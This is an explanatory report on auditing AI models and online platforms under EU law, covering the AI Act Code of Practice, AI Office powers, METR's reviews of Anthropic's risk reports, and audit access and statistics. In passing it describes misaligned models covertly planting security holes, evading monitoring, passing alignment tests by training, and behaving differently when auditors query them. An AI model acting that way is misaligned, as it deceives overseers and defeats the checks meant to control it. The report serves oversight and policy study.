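The company records all this in a model report, which also explains why it considers the risks acceptable. It must give the report to the AI Office by the time it releases the model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the company is acting in good faith, it may send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 working days later. It generally has to update the report for its most capable models at least every six months. The AI Office therefore learns about a model at about the same time as customers and does not approve it before release.

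| Document | What the AI Office gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The documentation, on request | Nothing compulsory |
| Summary of training content | The published summary | The same summary |
| Safety and security framework | The full text, within five working days of the company confirming it | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risks |
| Model report | The full text, by the time of release | A summary, under the same condition |
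| Serious incident report | The relevant information, without undue delay | Nothing compulsory |

The public summary of a model report must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms. The company may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would make its safeguards easier to defeat. It is also the first to judge whether publication is necessary, so the Code guarantees the public less than the DSA does.

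### When a company needs outside evaluators

Under the Code, a company must test a model with systemic risk internally and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, a company needs no outside evaluators if it has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed.

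The first exception suits small updates. If a company retrains a model to write better French, repeating every weapons test would waste time. But the comparison relies partly on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and a new version could gain a dangerous ability that the benchmarks do not measure.

The second exception exists because few organisations can do this work. The Code suggests that companies could search for evaluators through a public call lasting 20 working days. A company that offers poor terms or too little notice may find nobody, and would then have a reason to release the model without an outside test. It must justify in its model report why it used no outside evaluators, so the AI Office can at least ask what terms it offered.

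Evaluators must get adequate access, which can include the model's internal calculations and its chain of thought (the working notes some models write before answering). They should also be able to test the version with the fewest safeguards, because a model that refuses to explain how to attack a power station may still be able to, and a criminal could get around the refusal. The Code gives 20 working days as an example of enough time for most evaluations.

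### Who signed, and what signing changes

The Commission's list of signatories includes Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to extracts quoted by AI for Less Suffering. Anthropic also signed. xAI, the maker of Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the first list, which the Commission published that August.

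The duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply whether or not a company signs the Code. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies. A company that has not signed must propose other adequate means and persuade the Commission that they work. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission warns that such companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

The Code gives a signatory less protection than a harmonised standard would, because only a standard creates a presumption that the company complies. No such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. For now, companies meet in a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the Code. This may help them interpret phrases such as "similarly safe" consistently, but much of the interpretation then happens between the regulator and the companies it supervises.

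### What the AI Office can demand

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request and set a deadline. It can fine a provider for an incomplete or misleading answer.

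Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting the board of member states' representatives. It may do so to judge compliance when the provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It may request access to the model through an API (the connection software developers use to send a model questions) or through other technical means, including source code. Unlike the rules on high-risk systems, Article 92 does not make access to source code a last resort.

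Suppose a company reports that its model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, but the AI Office doubts the tests. The Office could first ask for the full results and the instructions the testers gave the model. If it still had doubts, it could appoint biologists to repeat the tests on the version with the fewest safeguards. If the biologists' results raised a serious concern, Article 93 would let the Commission request safeguards. The Commission could also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

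Outsiders can prompt an investigation. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk. The developer of the hiring tool can complain if the company behind its language model withholds the information that Article 53 requires. The rejected applicant has no equivalent right to complain about the model.

As of early December 2026, no case of the Commission using Article 91 or 92 was publicly known. Neither article requires it to announce a request, so it may have made some confidentially. Article 92 also requires the Commission to adopt detailed rules on how evaluations work and how it selects experts. Until a case becomes public, outsiders can judge only the powers as written, which are broad.

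### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models, and METR has reviewed several sections of them. The August 2026 report covers the period up to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low". A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer did not intend. For example, a misaligned model might secretly leave a hole in security software that it helps a company write.

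Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) outlines its argument in its table of contents as a series of linked claims. It says that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed, and that known misalignment should cause little harm. Severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour, undetected by Anthropic, is described as very unlikely. The report also claims that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm.

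Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to align the models. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

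The reason the risk is low matters as much as METR's agreement with Anthropic that it is low. If the risk is low because a model lacks the ability to do serious harm unnoticed, each more capable model weakens the case, even if nothing else changes. But if the risk were low because alignment training worked well, the conclusion might carry over to the next model.

Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The omission may not have been an attempt to mislead, because a detailed account of what monitoring misses could help someone evade it, but outsiders cannot tell whether such an omission is justified.

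According to The Next Web, the public report also disclosed that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons had not run on 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months. A company can disclose an embarrassing failure like this and still leave out evidence about another risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they would not have known if it left out a failed test. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions. The review came out on 20 October, more than three months after the period it covers.

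EU law did not require any of this. Article 55 leaves the evaluation to the provider, and under the Code, outsiders are asked to test models but not to judge whether a company's overall argument holds. The August report also covers "Model 2", an unreleased model that Anthropic does not plan to release. The AI Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so a model that a company uses only internally may fall outside the Act entirely. METR could examine Anthropic's argument about Model 2 because Anthropic chose to include the model in the report.

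### More access, but less to publish

METR had already shown that an outside reviewer can find a company's reasoning inadequate. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the claim in Anthropic's February report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development, and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. In a note published in May with two versions of the review, METR (2026) added that it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Anthropic was evidently open to correcting its report, unlike X in its replies to its DSA auditor.

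METR also ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026, on the risk that AI agents working inside these companies could escape the companies' control. The companies could not veto publication of the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but METR did not design the pilot to hold them robustly to account. Meta took part even though it had refused to sign the EU's Code, so a company's position on the Code is an imperfect guide to whether it allows outside assessment.

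Access then increased. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has. Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

On 5 November METR published two documents based on what it called a high-access assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

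A central question in the assessment was how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. The public version states that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

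The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate, but a reader could take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3 or 1.5. Nobody outside the company could have known how close the estimate was to 2 without the private report. Publishing the estimate of 1.97 and its uncertainty would have corrected that impression, and seems unlikely to have helped a competitor build a better model.

Some evidence may be missing from a published assessment because it is sensitive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and list which important kinds of evidence it could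 and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where other experts might disagree.

The October reviewers had seen little beyond one document and could publish their review without redactions. METR knew far more in November, and readers could check less of it. The November assessment is probably the better guide to the risk, because a conclusion based on a company's internal data should usually be more accurate than one based on the company's own account. But readers then have to trust the evaluator instead of the company, and the public can't easily test whether the evaluator deserves that trust.

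### Proposals for auditing frontier developers

Describing both of METR's reviews as "audited" would hide how different they were. The 2026 study *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much checking supports a conclusion. Auditors examine particular systems for a limited time at the first level and check the company continuously at the fourth, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. The study recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

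By this measure, METR's October review probably falls short of even the first level, because the reviewers read a report rather than examining a system. The review can still be useful, but readers who knew its level would not mistake it for an inspection. Regulators could also use the levels to require more checking for a model that might help build weapons than for one that is merely large.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*, focus on giving evaluators deeper access to a model without exposing it to theft. They argue that testing a model only through questions and answers can miss risks hidden in its internal workings, and they discuss technical safeguards for remote evaluations by outsiders. An evaluator could, for example, run tests on the company's machines and take away the results but not the model's parameters.

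Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that much of the discussion about auditing is premature. Cotra says that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine its developers. A company may report good results on alignment tests only because training taught the model to pass them. Cotra would rather have outside investigators work like scientists, looking for new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible.

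Public evidence would let companies copy each other's safety methods, which they can't easily share in private for legal and social reasons. It would also let scientists outside the industry join the debate over standards. And it would expose weak evaluators, because others could find the mistakes in their published methods and data. If evaluators publish only a verdict, a company can hire a friendly one and nobody will notice.

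Cotra is persuasive on loss of control, where two honest auditors could apply different standards and reach opposite conclusions. But some claims about safety are specific enough to verify now. An auditor with access to the logs could have determined long before eleven months had passed whether the filters against biological weapons ran on contractors' chats. Auditors could check such facts each quarter while scientists work on the harder questions.

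### Secrecy, cost and too few evaluators

Companies' strongest objection to these proposals is that wider access creates more opportunities for leaks. A stolen model could be more dangerous than the fault an evaluator was looking for. This risk is a good reason to vet evaluators and make them work on secure machines, as Tlaie and Farrell suggest, but a weaker reason to exclude them, because companies already trust many of their own employees with the same material. Cotra accepts that some redactions are necessary to protect intellectual property.

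Once evidence is published, a company can't take it back from competitors, so giving the evaluator the right to describe what was left out, as METR did in November, is a reasonable compromise. It would be more convincing if someone other than the company decided on the redactions. The AI Office could do this for EU cases, although officials bound by confidentiality rules would probably be cautious too.

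Beyond the evaluators' salaries, the company has to provide computing power, engineers to answer questions, and time. Twenty working days is a serious delay for a company that releases a new model every month or two, though testing can begin before the model is finished. The largest developers can manage this more easily than a small company that has adapted an existing model. The exception for similarly safe models should spare many smaller developers the expense, if they can show the similarity.

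The shortage of evaluators is harder to fix quickly with money alone. An evaluator may need to understand machine learning, computer security and virology, and AI companies compete to hire the same people. METR produced all the outside reviews described here, so a gap in its methods would affect all of them. The Commission can appoint its own experts under Article 92, but it will have to recruit them from the same small field.

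## What can an audit reveal, and what can it miss?

Even an honest and competent auditor sees only part of what a system does. She can run a limited number of tests, using whatever access the company or the law gives her, and the system may change soon afterwards. People also want audits to answer questions that no test can settle alone, such as whether a hiring tool is fair.

### How many applicants does a bias test need?

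The bank's hiring tool shortlisted 30% of qualified men and 24% of qualified women. Suppose an auditor measured these rates on 200 qualified men and 200 qualified women. Another 400 people would have given slightly different rates, so some or all of the six-point gap could be luck. The standard error estimates how much the gap would typically vary from one sample to the next:

standard error = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

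Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shortlisting rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each group. With 200 in each, the standard error is √(0.30 × 0.70/200 + 0.24 × 0.76/200), or about 4.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap, so it runs from 2.7 points in favour of women to 14.7 points in favour of men. The true gap could be zero or more than twice what the auditor measured. A company could truthfully report "no significant difference" from this test, but the test was too small to show that the tool is fair.

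With 2,000 people in each group, the standard error falls to 1.4 points and the interval runs from 3.3 to 8.7 points in favour of men. Chance alone is now unlikely to explain the gap. But if the developer's limit is five points, the auditor still cannot say whether the tool passes, because the true gap could be four points or eight. She would need about 15,000 people in each group to distinguish a six-point gap from the five-point limit.

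Smaller groups make this harder. If 5% of the 2,000 women are over 60, the auditor has only 100 people with whom to check whether the tool treats older women worse. Audits of online platforms have the same problem with languages. Sekwenz and colleagues note that the EU's audit rules call for attention to regional and linguistic differences. If one post in a thousand is in Maltese, a random sample of 10,000 posts will contain about ten in Maltese. The auditor can solve this by drawing a separate sample for each language.

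Auditors can largely fix sampling error with better methods, because running software another 10,000 times is usually easy. Finding 10,000 realistic job applications to test a hiring tool is harder, and an auditor who invents them may leave out the unusual careers that the tool handles badly.

### Failures too rare to find

Some harms are so rare that an auditor may never see one. Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 3,000 questions and it never gives dangerous medical advice. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 safe answers would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit after a test without failures is three divided by the number of trials.

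If people use the chatbot ten million times a day, an upper limit of 0.1% allows up to 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be far smaller, or even zero, but the auditor cannot tell from the test. To bring the limit down to ten failures a day, the auditor would need three million trials without a failure. People or software would have to judge all three million answers, and both make mistakes.

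The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble those users ask. If the auditor writes calm questions in English, her result does not cover a frightened teenager who writes in Slovak. Testers who try to make the chatbot fail will find problems faster, but they can't use their findings to estimate how often it fails for ordinary users, who behave differently.

### What each kind of access adds

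An auditor who can look inside a system depends less on guessing the right questions. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only query the system and study its answers. Grey-box access adds limited information about its inner workings, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its parameters, and lets the auditor train it further. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results.

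Black-box tests can prove that a failure exists, but Casper and colleagues argue that no finite number of queries can guarantee its absence without further assumptions. Queries also do not show which part of a product produced a response. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the model may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. The difference matters if another company later uses the same model without the filter. A company that recognises an auditor's queries could also make its product answer them differently from other users' queries.

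An auditor can ask a system or its maker for reasons, but those reasons may be false. *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) used automated accounts to collect TikTok's explanations for its recommendations, and compared them with what the accounts had done. TikTok attributed 34% of one account's recommendations to comments that the account had never made, a finding that Solarova and colleagues cite. TikTok also always included generic reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country. These may be true, but they don't explain why TikTok showed the video to one user and not to another in the same country.

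Mousavi and colleagues could expose the false explanations because they controlled the accounts and knew that one had never commented. An auditor who read only TikTok's explanations would have had no reason to doubt them. Similarly, according to Casper and colleagues, the justifications language models give for their decisions tend not to match how the models reached them.

Access to a model's parameters helps an auditor find failures she would not think to look for. She can calculate which small changes to an input would most affect the output, instead of trying changes at random. She can also train the model a little further to see whether harmful abilities that the developer tried to remove come back.

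White-box access can sometimes provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor who can only query the model has to collect conversations and look for flattery. If she can inspect the model's internal calculations, she can check whether they contain any trace of the user's politics. If there is no trace, the model can't be adapting its answers to the user's politics. An auditor could look for traces of an applicant's ethnic origin in the hiring tool in the same way. But failing to find a trace may only mean that her method was too weak, and finding one would not prove that the tool uses it. Casper and colleagues accept that these techniques are imperfect and hard to apply thoroughly to large models.

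Training data and records are the best evidence of what caused a problem. Without them, Buolamwini and Gebru could only guess at the reasons for the errors they had measured. Records of earlier tests also show an auditor what the company has already checked, so she can test something else.

| Access | What it adds | What it leaves open | Who can have it under EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Proof of particular failures, and error rates for the cases tested | Causes, and failures that nobody tried to produce | Anyone who can use the product, within its terms |
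| Explanations | The reasons that the company or system gives | Whether those reasons are true | Platform users, in general terms; people affected by certain AI decisions |
| Inner workings, including parameters | A faster search for failures, and some evidence that a problem is absent | How people use the system | The AI Office, for general-purpose models; DSA auditors, if the audit requires it; notified bodies, as a last resort |
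| Training data and records | Causes, and what the company knew | Whether the records are complete | DSA auditors, notified bodies and market surveillance authorities |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least the simplest kind of access, the ability to query the system, because queries give concrete evidence about how that particular system behaves. An auditor who has read every document but never used the hiring tool may not know that it crashes on CVs with foreign characters. This argument is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that queries are not enough. METR's October review of Anthropic, which relied on a written report, lacked query access.

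Companies have resisted deeper access. According to Casper and colleagues, Google told the EU in 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, that there would always be better ways than direct access to source code to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Google had a point about source code, but that doesn't justify withholding training data or parameters, which reveal much more about a trained model.

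To reduce the risk of leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors develop their tests on a mock version of the model and that the company then run them on the real one. Auditors could also work at the company's offices, just as more than 300 International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors work at nuclear sites. When Casper and colleagues wrote, publicly known outside audits of the leading models had mostly relied on queries. METR's recent work inside Anthropic shows that a large developer can give outsiders much more access.

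Not every audit requires deeper access. An auditor needs only an account to check whether a platform's menu includes a feed without profiling. But readers can't judge a statement such as "we found no evidence of bias" unless they know what the auditor could see, so Casper and colleagues want audit reports to disclose the access and methods behind each conclusion. Auditors could start now at almost no cost.

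### Data for researchers, and inspections

Tests with fake accounts show how a platform treats those accounts, but researchers can use its internal records to find out what real people saw. Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get data from a very large service. Under Article 40(12), they can ask the service for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts, in a form they can analyse. Under Article 40(4), "vetted" researchers can obtain data that is not public, such as the posts that users reported or the results of experiments in which the service tried a new feature on some users.

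To be vetted, applicants must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks or the measures against them, and commit to publishing their results free of charge, according to guidance from the European Commission (2025). They must also be independent of commercial interests and show that they can keep the data secure. The regulator in the country where the service is established decides on applications. For most services this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

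The second route has so far produced very little. Applications opened on 28 October 2025, and regulators had received 49 by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that regulators had not approved any by mid-September 2026, citing a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

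*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes how one of the first applications for platform data failed. A team of two computer scientists and a lawyer wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams spread political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research interface did not reliably provide, and for internal material such as reported posts and moderation guidelines. They applied on the day the portal opened and received a rejection from the Irish regulator on 19 February 2026.

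The application failed on five of seven points. The regulator found, for instance, that the team had not justified the data and time periods it asked for or shown that it could meet the security requirements. The researchers worked full time at two Dutch universities, but they did not prove that they qualified as researchers because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for treating the application like a request for research funding rather than a legal procedure. They also think strict conditions are right for data this sensitive.

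Strict security is easy to defend, since a leak could expose what millions of people watch. But a missing translation doesn't affect whether researchers can protect data, so regulators could let applicants correct such mistakes quickly. Applicants also have to ask for data without knowing exactly what a company holds. Services are supposed to publish catalogues of their data, but according to Bruns, Weller called these superficial. More detailed catalogues would help researchers ask for less data and justify their requests better.

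The first route is further along because the Commission has enforced it. It fined X in December 2025, partly over access to public data, and accepted commitments from AliExpress. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that on 16 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to improve transparency and researchers' access, and gave the company six months to carry it out. Researchers should therefore be able to tell by early 2027 whether access to X has improved.

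An inspection goes further than either route because officials, rather than the company, choose which records to examine. The DSA lets the Commission inspect a very large service's premises and demand explanations of its algorithms, and the AI Office has similar powers over the AI systems it supervises. An inspection could reveal, for example, that engineers warned managers about a problem that was left out of the risk assessment. Inspectors have had little work under the AI Act so far because the rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply and the Commission has not announced any model evaluations.

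### Which measure of fairness?

With more data and access, the auditor could measure precisely how the hiring tool treats men and women, but that would not settle whether the treatment is fair. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the bank, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. The developer can offer two versions of the tool, each of which shortlists 80 people.

| | Men | Women |
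|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 30 |
| Version A shortlists | 50 qualified | 30 qualified |
| Version B shortlists | 40 qualified | 30 qualified and 10 unqualified |

Version A shortlists every qualified applicant, so they all have the same chance, but it shortlists 50% of the men and 30% of the women. Version B shortlists 40% of each group, but a qualified woman is certain to be shortlisted while a qualified man has an 80% chance. If different shares of men and women are qualified, even a tool that never made a mistake could not equalise both the shortlisting rates for the two groups and the chances of their qualified applicants.

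A less accurate tool could equalise both measures. If it shortlisted 40 qualified men, 24 qualified women and 16 unqualified women, each group would have a selection rate of 40%, and each qualified applicant would have an 80% chance of being shortlisted. But the tool would shortlist 16 of the 70 unqualified women and none of the 50 unqualified men, so a third measure, the selection rate among unqualified applicants, would be unequal.

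The choice between these measures is political. Someone who believes that women had fewer chances to qualify might prefer Version B, while someone who thinks a bank should consider only present ability might prefer Version A. EU discrimination law doesn't prescribe a formula and allows employers to justify some unequal outcomes. The 30% and 24% in the sampling example were rates among qualified applicants, so that test already used one of these measures. Amsterdam chose an equal burden of wrongful investigations as the measure for its welfare model.

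More access would still help an auditor find out who decided that 50 men and 30 women were qualified. If the developer took these numbers from past recruiters' decisions, and those recruiters underrated women, the true number of qualified women is higher and Version A is less fair than it looks. An auditor who can read the training records could discover this. Lawmakers could also require developers to publish several measures side by side, so the bank can see what it is choosing.

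### Harms that arise only in use

A system can pass every test of its individual outputs and still cause harm through the way people use it. One video about dieting is unlikely to hurt a teenager, but hundreds in a month might. Research that Solarova and colleagues cite found that many harms appear only in patterns of exposure and interaction, so an auditor who compares inputs with outputs will miss them.

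Harm can also come from many organisations using the same product. If one bank's hiring tool wrongly ranks an applicant near the bottom, she can apply to another bank. But if every bank in her city uses that tool, she may not find a job in banking at all. An audit of any single bank would not reveal this harm.

Researchers can improve audits by asking volunteers to request their own data from a platform under the GDPR and donate it. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of donated TikTok histories, which found that users did not finish most of the videos they saw. Fake accounts that watch every video to the end therefore imitate most users poorly. But researchers who use donated data cannot control what people do, so they struggle to separate the platform's influence from the users' own tastes.

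Platforms avoid this problem when they run randomised experiments on real users. Vetted researchers could request the results under Article 40(4), and these would probably reveal more about these harms than better fake accounts would. Audits as the DSA defines them are a weak substitute for those results. Scott and Jahangir note that the 2026 risk assessments and audits do not address whether companies keep users safe.

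Some harms will become visible only after release, however good the methods are. The bias in Amsterdam's model returned when the city tried it on live applications. Lawmakers can decide how small a trial must be, who must agree to it and when it must stop, but they cannot use an audit to determine how much harm to accept for the sake of what they might learn from a trial.

### Systems that change after the audit

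An audit's findings may be out of date within a few months. To test how long findings about TikTok remain accurate, Mosnar and colleagues repeated earlier fake-account studies in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after the main original study.

The researchers ran the accounts in pairs. In the basic test, both accounts scrolled through 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart, and watched each video to the end or for two minutes. In the other tests, one account differed in a single way, such as its location, how long it watched videos on a topic, or whether it liked them. The researchers judged how much that factor mattered by how much more the two accounts' recommendations differed than those of identical pairs.

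The earlier study had found that following an account influenced TikTok's recommendations most. In 2025, watching a video had the strongest effect, and longer or repeated viewing strengthened it. When Mosnar and colleagues repeated some tests shortly afterwards, they found no significant differences, so chance is unlikely to explain the change.

The study does not establish that TikTok changed its algorithm in this way. Data the researchers obtained from TikTok about their fake accounts suggested that the platform may have ignored likes and follows in some tests, and the website's follow button did not seem to work even for ordinary accounts. Choosing another way to measure personalisation could also lead to completely different findings. The study is therefore good evidence that old results are unreliable, but weaker evidence about what TikTok's system now does.

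Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months repeating the work, partly because they had to rewrite software that no longer worked with TikTok's site. They published their code so that others could repeat their audit with less effort, and they recommend audits that run continuously. Yearly DSA audits are too infrequent to catch a change that lasts a few weeks, such as one made just before an election.

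More access would make frequent tests cheaper and easier to interpret. If a platform gave auditors a log of every significant change to its recommender system, they could repeat a test after such a change and see whether the results differed because of the algorithm or because users had begun posting different videos. Lawmakers would still have to decide which changes justify a new check, as the AI Act already does for high-risk systems with its rule on substantial modifications.

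### Risks without an agreed benchmark

For some risks, auditors have no accepted standard to compare their findings against. The EU's audit rules require evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable but, as Solarova and colleagues point out, set no specific thresholds. Terms such as "plain and intelligible language" also have no agreed definition. For AI more broadly, Verma and colleagues list the lack of standard tools and measures among the main obstacles to auditing.

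Official guidance can help auditors reach a clear conclusion. In 2026, Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Scott and Jahangir report that its auditor, FTI, rejected this argument and found the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub's privacy concern is serious, but the Commission's guidelines on minors give auditors a public position to measure such arguments against.

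Harm to public debate is harder to audit, because an auditor could count every false election date in a feed and still not know how many are acceptable, or whether a feed that favours angry but truthful posts is harmful. Those are political choices, and a government that made them in detail would gain influence over what its critics may say. It would be safer for lawmakers to set limits only for narrow, checkable matters such as voting dates, and otherwise to require companies to publish their measurements.

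Loss of human control over AI is a different case, because almost everyone agrees that it would be bad. As Cotra points out, there is no settled way to measure the danger, so research would help more than a vote. Researchers can't develop such a measure without studying the most capable models, so they need access to them.

Solarova and colleagues also warn that standards can become too rigid to suit different platforms and changing algorithms. A company that knows the exact test may improve its score without reducing the harm. Regulators could limit this by specifying what auditors must measure, such as how often minors see advertising based on profiling, while letting them vary the accounts, topics and dates they use.

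## Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays it?

An auditor with good methods and full access may still hesitate to tell a client that it has broken the law. Very large services choose and pay the firms that audit them, and decide whether to hire those firms again. Makers of biometric systems will also choose and pay their notified bodies. EU law restricts many other ties between companies and their assessors, but it still lets companies choose and pay them.

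### The rules for DSA auditors

Article 37(3) of the DSA, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, sets three limits on the auditing firm:

- Other services: the firm may not sell the company non-audit services related to the matters audited, from 12 months before the audit begins until 12 months after it ends.
- Years of service: the firm may not do these audits for the same company for more than ten consecutive years.
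- Fees: the fee may not depend on the audit's result.

The European Commission's detailed audit rules give examples of the forbidden services. A firm should not audit a platform if it has recently trained the platform's staff, maintained its software, moderated its content or tested its DSA compliance for internal purposes. The rules do allow a firm that audits the company's accounts to carry out the DSA audit too. EY, for instance, audits Facebook and YouTube under the DSA and has long audited the accounts of their owners, Meta and Alphabet. EY could lose much more than the DSA audit fee if a harsh audit damaged one of these relationships.

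The rule on fees also leaves a large gap. A platform may not promise its auditor a bonus for a positive opinion, but it may give the next year's contract to another firm after a negative one. The ten-year limit doesn't guarantee a minimum term, so an auditor in its second year can hope for eight more years of fees if the client stays satisfied.

The company must check that an auditor meets the independence conditions before selecting it. No public authority has to license the auditor or approve the choice. Once the audit begins, the company may not influence the auditor's methods or conclusions, including through incentives in the contract.

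### The rules for notified bodies

Notified bodies face stricter rules in some respects. A national authority must designate them, and according to the European Commission's *Article 31* page, they must be independent of the system's provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither the bodies nor their assessors may be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or do consultancy work that could conflict with their independence. The consultancy ban has no 12-month limit.

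Article 31 does not address who pays the notified body, how the body and its client set the fee or how long they may work together. The EU's 2008 framework for product law contains a model clause that forbids tying assessors' pay to the number or results of their assessments, but Article 31 omits it. A body that tied pay to either might still breach its general duty of impartiality, but an explicit ban would be easier to enforce.

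### X changes its auditor

FTI carried out X's first audit between March and August 2024 and was the only auditor in that round to find a breach of the duties on systemic risks. FTI's independence is hard to check from outside. According to the declaration in X's published audit report, FTI checked for conflicts of interest and assigned only staff who had not worked on any X matter in the previous 12 months. But Article 37 restricts the whole firm, and the declaration does not specify what other FTI staff had done for X.

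X accepted much of FTI's advice when it replied a month later. It repaired a contact page that EU authorities and users had trouble reaching. It also agreed to publish how accurate its content moderation is in each EU language, where FTI had found a breach. The following year BDO confirmed that X had published this information. The first audit therefore seems to have produced at least one improvement that outsiders can see.

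X refused FTI's advice on systemic risks and on its advertising database because the Commission was investigating both and might contradict FTI. This is a fair reason to postpone an expensive redesign that the Commission's decision could make pointless, but a poor reason to reject FTI's advice to measure whether a safeguard works, since X would need that information whatever the Commission decided.

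X then replaced FTI with BDO, which agreed terms with X on 26 March 2025. BDO reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation, so X's second audit did not include the two systemic-risk breaches that FTI had found, although nobody had found that X had corrected them.

BDO also disagreed with FTI on protecting minors. The investigation does not explain this disagreement, because BDO did assess that duty, giving X a fully positive conclusion and no recommendations. BDO asked staff about X's measures, noted that X's 2023 risk assessment covered minors, and checked that X removes users under 13 and restricts the advertisements shown to those under 18. None of these steps would detect a 12-year-old who claims to be 20. The public report is partly redacted, so BDO may have done more than readers can see.

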